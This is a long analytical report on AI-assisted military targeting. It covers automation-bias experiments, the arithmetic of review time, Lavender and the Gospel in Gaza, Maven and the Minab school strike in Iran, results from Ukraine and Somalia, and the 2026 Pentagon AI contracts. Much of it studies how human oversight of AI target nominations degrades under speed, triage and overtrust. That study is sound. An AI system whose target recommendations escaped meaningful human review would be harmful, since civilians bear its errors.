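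In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds to look. Participants gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in it, and 16 per cent among those with the most.

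The paper interprets the curve as a little knowledge making people overconfident in the technology. If this is right, a short introductory course could leave staff more trusting than no course. However, the percentages measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often they made errors, because the advice was correct about half the time and switching was then the right choice.

### Cadets, radiologists and other trained reviewers

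*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are shares of all the easier trials, about half of which came with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

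This is the best evidence that trained people can resist a machine's mistakes at speed. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was a human or an AI. That is sensible, but it helps only if the description is true. An officer who is told that a system passed its tests, but not that the tests took place over a different landscape, will trust it just as much, with less justification.

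Cadets and civilians looked equally prone to reject correct advice, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Those figures deserve less weight because the number of trials matches the number of easier rounds in which participants received any AI advice. The totals therefore seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so participants had nothing to change.

The comparison between cadets and civilians has weaknesses too. The civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets answered three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The study also could not measure failures to act when the software raises no alarm, which is how a reviewer might miss a bus beside a target. Finally, every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewing officer usually starts with the nomination on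 the screen.

Experiments in medicine have tested people with far more experience of their task than a cadet has of identifying aircraft. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the share for very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

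Those last two results are close to the rates of one fifth and one half assumed in the illustrative arithmetic. The match is a coincidence, and military reviewers might do better or worse, but the results show that neither rate is an absurd assumption for skilled professionals who have the evidence in front of them.

The cadets probably did much better than the radiologists because the advice they received was easier to check. They had to match three visible shapes against a guide, while reading a mammogram takes judgement, and good radiologists can disagree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that across studies, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. It also reports that adding the AI's reasons does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

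Target reviews vary in the same way. Confirming that an object is a mobile radar is like the aircraft task. Deciding what a warehouse is for, or who lives in a house, is more like reading a mammogram, and often harder, because the relevant fact may not appear in any image.

Results on overtrust are mixed. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found that participants openly doubted a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with cybersecurity recommendations from AI. People may well resist moral advice from a machine, but a target nomination may not provoke the same resistance because it is usually presented as a fact about what is at a location. People who defer too much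 also may not notice it, so their own accounts are limited evidence.

People can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training officers only to doubt their software would make some errors of this kind more likely.

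How far these findings apply to a real targeting cell is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but that population was students. Serving staff have advantages that none of these participants had, including colleagues to ask, lawyers, and years of practice with the same equipment. But they also work when exhausted and frightened, and they often never learn whether a past target was correct, so they struggle to discover their bad habits. The experiments do not test the fourth condition, because no participant risked a career by saying no. On this evidence, training probably reduces misplaced trust a good deal, but it may not eliminate it where the evidence is hard to check.

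### Whether more time helps

Haste is central to the warning about AI targeting, but research on time pressure has produced mixed results. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They worked under a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the experts rely on the AI more, and their mistakes became larger.

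In targeting, a larger mistake could mean striking the wrong building, when a slower reviewer would have been off by a few metres. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that hurried people rely on automation more, while others found that they rely on it less.

Extra time can make people more likely to defer to an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, cites an experiment in which participants given longer to decide were more likely to abandon their own answer for the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer but, if anything, deferred more to wrong advice. Higher stakes and more time may give people more opportunity to worry about overruling the machine.

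People may also not use the time they have to check a target. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton business school research showing that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Fatigue is another problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of spotting underwater threats with software that marks possible ones, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. They also performed no better with the software than without it during their alert hours.

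The warning about speed therefore needs a qualification. A reviewer who has too little time to open the evidence cannot check the target, however skilled they are. Once there is enough time for that, more time helps only if the reviewer uses it to examine something the software did not supply.

### Using AI to free time for judgement

Supporters of military AI reasonably argue that software can ease the workload problem by taking over tedious work and leaving people more time to think. The US Air Force tested part of this idea in its DASH experiments, where AI tools and human staff planned how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second round, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of them would have worked.

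The tools improved quickly. In the third round, according to Nellis Air Force Base, they produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the plans from the best tools were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This compares the best machines with ordinary human performance, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Breaking Defense (2026) also reported that at least one AI made fewer errors than the staff did. A military would be making a mistake if it kept a slow and error-prone human method for this work out of respect for human judgement.

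However, the DASH tools planned how to strike targets that had already been chosen. A viable plan can still be aimed at the wrong target, such as a food depot. The benefit for oversight depends on how commanders use the minutes they save.

Suppose 20 people handle 60 targets an hour and spend 20 minutes of work on each, 12 moving data and 8 judging whether the target is right. Software then cuts the 12 minutes to 2. The commander can keep the pace at 60 targets an hour, which raises the time for judgement to 18 minutes, or double it to 120 and leave the time for judgement at 8. At 1,000 targets an hour, the team would have 72 seconds of work per target, less than the 2 minutes still needed to move data.

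The software allows any of these choices. Public information suggests that commanders have used much of the gain to strike more targets. CSIS describes the first day's strikes on Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Probasco reports that the general who championed the system in the 18th Airborne Corps judged his developers' progress by targeting efficiency. That was a reasonable way to get useful software built, but developers judged this way get no credit when an officer spends 18 minutes on a target and then rejects it.

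Faster tools can also create more to review. ExecutiveGov reported that AI tools in the second DASH round generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need 100 hours to read them all, so the software has to select the few that a commander sees.

### Sorting targets by risk

Not every target needs 20 minutes of review. A radar transmitting from an empty hillside needs less than a flat in a crowded street, and giving both the same time takes reviewers' attention away from the flat. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hourly nominations are low-risk and get one minute each, and the other 100 get 20 minutes each. The work then needs 49 reviewers instead of 334, a larger reduction than any other reply offers.

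Its weakness is that someone or something must sort the files before anyone has looked at them closely. The warehouse would have gone into the low-risk pile because its file described a military store with a few guards. Misidentifying a target often means misjudging its risk too, so the files that most need a long review may not get one.

The title of Talbert's article refers to the triage trap, a problem related to automation bias. Automation bias is giving too much weight to one of several visible options. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve the single target on the screen or approve nothing. Talbert describes an exercise in which an AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a particular person. The person left by a side door with head lowered and a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below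 more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst found the person, who had an uneven walk, only after another sensor prompted a review of the footage. The AI had not malfunctioned, but nobody was watching the feed it had moved down the list.

Random checks would help commanders learn how reliable their sorting is. If reviewers gave 45 of the hour's 900 low-risk targets the full 20 minutes, the headquarters would need about 15 more people. If 20 of the 900 were wrong, the sample would contain one of them on average, which is enough to judge the sorting over several days, but the other 19 would not get the full review that hour.

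Software could also adjust to the reviewer's condition. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes assigning work to people based on their cognitive load, which the computer platform can already measure, and warns against any scheme that assumes reviewers don't tire. In targeting, the software might slow the flow of nominations when a night shift starts approving them faster than it can read them.

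### Adding reviewers

If 1,000 nominations an hour need 334 reviewers, a military can in principle hire them. Covering three shifts a day would take about 1,000 people, half the size of the 2003 cell. On this view, giving officers only 72 seconds per target would be a choice to cut staff as well as increase the pace.

Adding reviewers would not by itself meet the other conditions, though. Reviewers need security clearances, training and access to the underlying intelligence. Most of those added in a rapid expansion would be inexperienced, and inexperienced people did worst in the mammogram study. Expertise was scarce even before AI increased the demand for it, which is why the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target.

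A second reviewer is more useful when they work from different evidence than the first. If each reviewer catches half of 100 mistakes, about 25 get through when their evidence differs, but up to 50 can get through when both read the same summary, because the second may catch none that the first missed. Talbert recommends separating the person who finds a target from the person who authorises the strike, which is mostly American practice already. This protects civilians far better if the second person also checks a different source.

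### An adversary who moves faster

The hardest objection to answer is that an enemy may act faster. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that rivals are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, and that the whole cycle runs at a human pace as long as a person makes the decision. Delay can harm civilians as well as soldiers, because a launcher that escapes during a 20-minute review may fire at a city that evening.

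Extra reviewers shorten the queue but do not remove the delay, because each target still needs its own review. Several people can split a review and work at the same time, which helps a little, but this does not shorten the wait when they need a drone to arrive.

The argument is right for some tasks. Talbert accepts that when missiles or swarms of drones are seconds away, machines may need to act before people can. Even then, acting quickly carries risks. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence crews trusted automated threat classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people by Horowitz and Kahn's count. A commander may still prefer that risk to leaving a base undefended.

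The argument for speed is strong for incoming weapons and moving launchers, but weak for fixed targets, such as buildings, that have been on file for years. The ordinary cycle for planning air strikes lasts 72 hours, so spending 20 minutes checking a warehouse adds little delay. A headquarters that rushes checks on fixed targets because other targets are urgent accepts the risk of error and gains very little.

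A capable enemy can also exploit haste. Talbert cites open reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew the opposing side's strikes away from real equipment. The opposing side lost about half its force. The details are thin, but the reasoning is sound. If an enemy learns what a targeting system favours, it can supply decoys to match, and the side that fires fastest will use up its missiles on them. Careful checks therefore have military as well as moral value against such an opponent.

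*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes to resolve the conflict between oversight and speed by having people command at a higher level instead of controlling each action, leaving execution to machines and junior units. In targeting, a commander might spend a day deciding which kinds of target the system may attack, where, for how long and with what limit on civilian harm, and then let it work at its own pace within those rules.

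This would let people make their judgements when they have time to think. It would also remove the check on each individual target, the only point at which anyone could have discovered that the missile store had become a food depot. INSS warns that, as human authority moves towards design and advance authorisation, responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes harder to say who made a particular decision. A system that chose and attacked targets under this kind of standing permission would be an autonomous weapon rather than a decision-support system, regardless of the rank of the officer who signed the permission.

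## What AI-assisted targeting has done in recent wars

The public evidence is uneven and comes mainly from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Israeli intelligence officers have described how many seconds they gave each target in Gaza, but the Israeli army disputes their account. In Iran, journalists have reconstructed one American mistake in detail, but the Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent reviewing that target. Ukraine's drones show how AI can improve aim. Somalia, where American forces tried early versions of Maven, offers a rare comparison of strikes before and after they began using the software.

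### Lavender and the twenty-second check

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reported that Israel's army had used an AI system of that name to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Guardian ran a parallel story, but the two reports are not independent, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

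Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score for how closely their behaviour and contacts resembled those of known militants. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it produced more names. At one stage the list held 37,000 people. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked, though Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, says the reports describe strikes on "thousands" of targets.

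The army approved the list for general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. From then on, officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Checking that a target was male would have caught very few of these errors. The check could catch women listed by mistake, because the armed groups have almost no women in their ranks, but it would not catch a policeman, a male rescue worker or a man who shared a militant's name. Abraham's sources said the software sometimes marked people like these.

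Lack of time only partly explains why these reviews were so short. The officer quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) did "dozens" of them a day, and even 90 would take only half an hour. The officer also claimed to add nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Spending 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 people would have taken about 12,300 hours, or a month of eight-hour shifts for 50 reviewers. Israel might have struggled to find 50 people able to read the raw intelligence, but longer reviews were possible. Commanders had decided that the army didn't need them. Abraham's sources also described superiors who kept demanding more targets, and the software made that demand easy to meet.

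A second tool, called Where's Daddy?, determined when to strike. According to The Conversation, it tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. Abraham reported that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Under those rules, strikes would have killed many civilians even if everyone Lavender marked had been a militant.

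### The Gospel, and Israel's answer

Lavender marked people, while an older system, Habsora in Hebrew and usually called the Gospel in English, proposed buildings. The Conversation reports that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day in the brief 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year previously. The 20-second figure covers only the names Lavender marked, not the time officers spent on the Gospel's buildings.

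The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, and said that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Officers can ignore a directive, and a database that ranks people by suspicion plays a large part in identifying them, whatever its owner calls it. Records of how long analysts kept each file open would resolve much of the disagreement, but only the army has them.

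Later reporting supported parts of Abraham's account, especially of the rules on civilian harm. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, an unusually high limit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so about one in six of the dead was a named fighter on those figures. The military disputed the numbers, and the database omits dead fighters the military could not name. The death toll also covers every kind of attack in the war, so nobody can use it to calculate Lavender's error rate.

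### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The number of targets reached at least 1,000 in the first 24 hours and passed 3,000 within days, according to The Decoder. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

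An opinion article in Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, gives a still higher figure. It says Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, up from fewer than 100 before the military added AI. That is about 208 an hour, enough to occupy 70 reviewers if each target took 20 minutes. But processing a target may only mean updating its record, so the figure may be a poor guide to how many files reached an approving officer.

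Rudaw also relays a comparison by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that preparing 1,000 targets in Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to less than five minutes. Sankar meant this as praise, and most of the time saved may have been clerical. Other people would also have reviewed the targets afterwards. Still, an analyst who spends five minutes on a building has far fewer chances to notice a playground than one who spends 50 hours.

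Language models had a part in the campaign, though accounts of it vary. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was one component of Maven, not the system that ran the targeting. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how Maven was being used. Google signed its own classified agreement two months after the bombing began, so the opening strikes are not evidence about Gemini.

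### The school in Minab

About an hour into the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 95 wounded.

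The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a wall separated the two by 2016 and that the school had its own website. American records still listed the site as military.

The fullest account of what went wrong is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post by a writer openly hostile to the administration, relays the investigation's details, but they do not fully support its headline. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did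 not feed the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who planned the strike almost seven years later.

Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, EconoTimes reports. The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and an order for a very large opening assault left staff little time. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to Erfan, some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

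The case closely resembles the invented warehouse, except that the evidence of the mistake was public. Anyone with time to compare old and recent satellite pictures, or to search for the school's name, could have found it.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists' work included checks of this kind, but none of them assessed the site before the strike. Erfan reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take one specialist about 42 eight-hour days, or ten specialists just over four. Planners usually know about fixed sites well before a war, so the old team could probably have screened most of the buildings targeted on the first day if asked early enough.

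Minab therefore partly supports the warning about speed. Haste removed one chance to catch the error, and misplaced trust in the software removed another. But people had created the error years earlier by failing to share a correction, and human decisions about staffing and timing left little to stop it.

### What officials have said about AI's part

The earliest official leaks about the school strike in Iran suggested that people were at fault. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators were examining the work of Central Command and of the two agencies that supply it with target intelligence and satellite imagery. It added that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed human reviewers working with outdated information. The Philadelphia Inquirer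 (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment when asked whether AI had a role.

Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's can both be right. People maintained the record, cut the specialists and approved the strike, while Maven passed on the bad record quickly and in a form that some of them trusted. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's account does not contradict him, and the dispute is over what that person knew when deciding.

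The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings on the Iran school strike. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, which cites an official who attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that legislators were still asking for the findings. By late October the Pentagon had set no date to publish them. Cooper has conceded only that the explosion "correlated" with an American attack.

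The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence breached the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions. Under that standard, a commander can't use the software's recommendation as a defence if a simple check was available.

Central Command has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. Staff also use more public information and refresh planned targets before a strike. The Pentagon says Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Maven also cannot correct the main intelligence database, so a person must still fix any wrong entry, though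 someone is now more likely to be alerted to it.

These changes are the best argument that AI could have prevented the disaster. Software is well suited to comparing old and new pictures of thousands of buildings, which is tedious for people. The military had put speed first and added this check only after the disaster at the school.

### Ukraine

American officials gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven after Russia's invasion in 2022, and the commander of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps later called the war a laboratory. Airwars describes mixed results, with snow, dense foliage and decoys causing errors. Most targets were vehicles and troops at the front, which analysts can check against a picture.

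AI also guides drones in the last seconds of an attack. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone on it after Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot can then no longer call the drone back. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that Minab had exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

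Reports in 2026 described soldiers killed by fully autonomous drones. These cases offer little evidence on whether an officer can check a stream of AI target nominations. They do show that the distinction between autonomous weapons and systems that nominate targets for human review, which the Pentagon's replies depend on, is already hard to maintain in a war where radio links often fail.

### The claim that AI spares civilians

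Many supporters of AI-assisted targeting say that it protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", in a statement relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The argument for this is sensible. An accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead, software can instantly compare a target with a list of hospitals, and a force that plans quickly has time to wait until a street is empty.

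Better guidance, however, reduces harm to bystanders only when the target is correct. Ukraine's guided drones are more accurate in the sense that they hit what the pilot chose. The missiles at Minab were accurate in that sense too, but they hit a school because the choice was wrong.

The published figures on choosing targets are old, but they show machines doing worse than people. Livingstone cites tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Bot Mutiny cites Katrina Manson's book on the project, which reports that the first models scored below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. Image models have improved greatly, and today's would probably do much better. But Maven's supporters have mainly published figures for output, not for civilian deaths.

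One case from Syria shows why good detection may not be enough. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the passengers as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not tell who was inside, and without it the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

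Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived, in December 2017, with the two years after, using Airwars' records. Bot Mutiny sets out the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

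If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came with the increase in strikes and 19 with the higher toll per strike. Software meant to find more targets would be expected to increase the number of strikes, but the higher toll per strike is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI spares civilians.

Shabibi does not conclude that Maven caused the increase, and the data could not support that conclusion. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted rules requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The looser rules covered the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison mixes their effect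 with Maven's. Measuring from March 2017 would separate the two better but leave few strikes to count.

The records also have gaps. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries bomb Somalia and that some strikes attributed to the United States may have been carried out by another country. On a fair reading, the evidence from Somalia does not support the claim that AI reduces harm, and only weakly supports the claim that it increases harm.

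### Why the cause is hard to establish

Outsiders usually cannot find out which strikes used AI, and the military may not know either. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that computer vision had helped find threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Pentagon later accepted responsibility and sent his family a condolence letter.

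When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of its use at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second statement gives reason to doubt the first, because someone who doesn't know whether the strike was on Moore's list has not traced how the target was found. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology, so the absence of AI from their findings is not evidence that it is safe.

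GZERO Media observes that people now blame AI when a strike goes wrong even without evidence that anyone used it. Lawfare compares Minab with two earlier mistakes in Afghanistan: the 2015 American attack on a hospital, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Even with full access to the logs, anyone measuring what AI changed would need to compare a similar war fought under the same rules without it. Armies tend to adopt the software while widening a campaign, relaxing their rules or cutting their staff, as happened in Somalia and before the attack on Iran. In Gaza, commanders set both Lavender's threshold and the number of civilian deaths they would accept. A different commander using the same software could have produced a much shorter list and far fewer deaths.

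People arguing over blame for Minab tend to miss that AI could have contributed to the deaths by allowing more targets onto the list, even if every recommendation it gave matched the record. The old database could have led to a strike on the school without any AI. But without the tenfold increase that CSIS credits to Maven, the first day's list would have held only about 100 targets. Planners might then have left a minor site next to a naval base for later, or they might have struck it anyway.

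Better figures on civilian harm would reduce the uncertainty, but the Pentagon now publishes fewer of them in at least one theatre. US forces had carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, a record. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so the official figures in the Somalia comparison cannot be extended to cover the current version of Maven.

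## What the 2026 Pentagon agreements permit

American forces were already using a language model in their targeting software when Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, so the agreement did not introduce AI-assisted targeting. Whether it greatly expanded what the Pentagon may do depends on what the Pentagon could do before.

### The position in 2025

In 2024, Google's cloud service won approval to host top-secret work for the Pentagon, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. On 28 May 2025, Google announced clearance for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's label for networks that hold secret data. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that customers could already use Gemini at both the secret and top-secret levels.

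Clearance of this kind means that the Pentagon judges the cloud secure enough to hold secrets. The contract, not the clearance, determines what staff may ask the model to do.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would build AI agents for work that included warfighting and intelligence. The office also named the Maven Smart System among the platforms where staff could access AI models. According to contract documents obtained by The Intercept (2026), the companies' prototypes ranged from automated decision-making to logistics and became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

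Military use was therefore part of the arrangement from the start. The conditions attached to it changed in 2026.

### The April agreement and the May announcement

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services, according to the court record in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The provision was the Pentagon's standard condition from January, although the commentator Zvi calls such language highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Google accepted a version of it on 27 April.

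The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms the next day, citing one person familiar with the matter. Google's government-business unit described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract, according to a Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering its classified networks, according to the final text of the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Some reports count only seven because the first press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle (2026) published its own notice the same day.

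Not all eight companies are supplying new AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply computing infrastructure. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising the details.

The announcement covers Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. It permits "lawful operational use", and its stated aims are to combine data, understand situations and help with decisions. It doesn't include prices, start dates or contract language.

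### How reliable the reported wording is

The full Google contract is secret, but the most important phrase in its reported terms, "lawful use", is well supported. An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office confirmed the language to the Washington Examiner for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), and a source confirmed it to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

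The other clauses have weaker support. Reuters could not verify them, and Urwin (2026) notes in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* that Google confirmed the contract exists but did not discuss its details. According to EconoTimes, the BBC later reported the same limits on surveillance and weapons. However, the BBC may not have had a separate source. The quoted limit is more credible because Google has used very similar wording in public.

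The quoted text of Google's deal does address mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though only weakly. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* carelessly described the deal as having no exceptions for either.

The leak covers little of Google's contract with the Pentagon. The unpublished parts might define "appropriate" oversight or let Google end the contract if the Pentagon ignored the limits. The Intercept's lawsuit has produced one contract for OpenAI's classified work, and the outlet is waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

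### "Any lawful government purpose"

This clause allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for any purpose the law does not forbid, rather than only for uses on an approved list.

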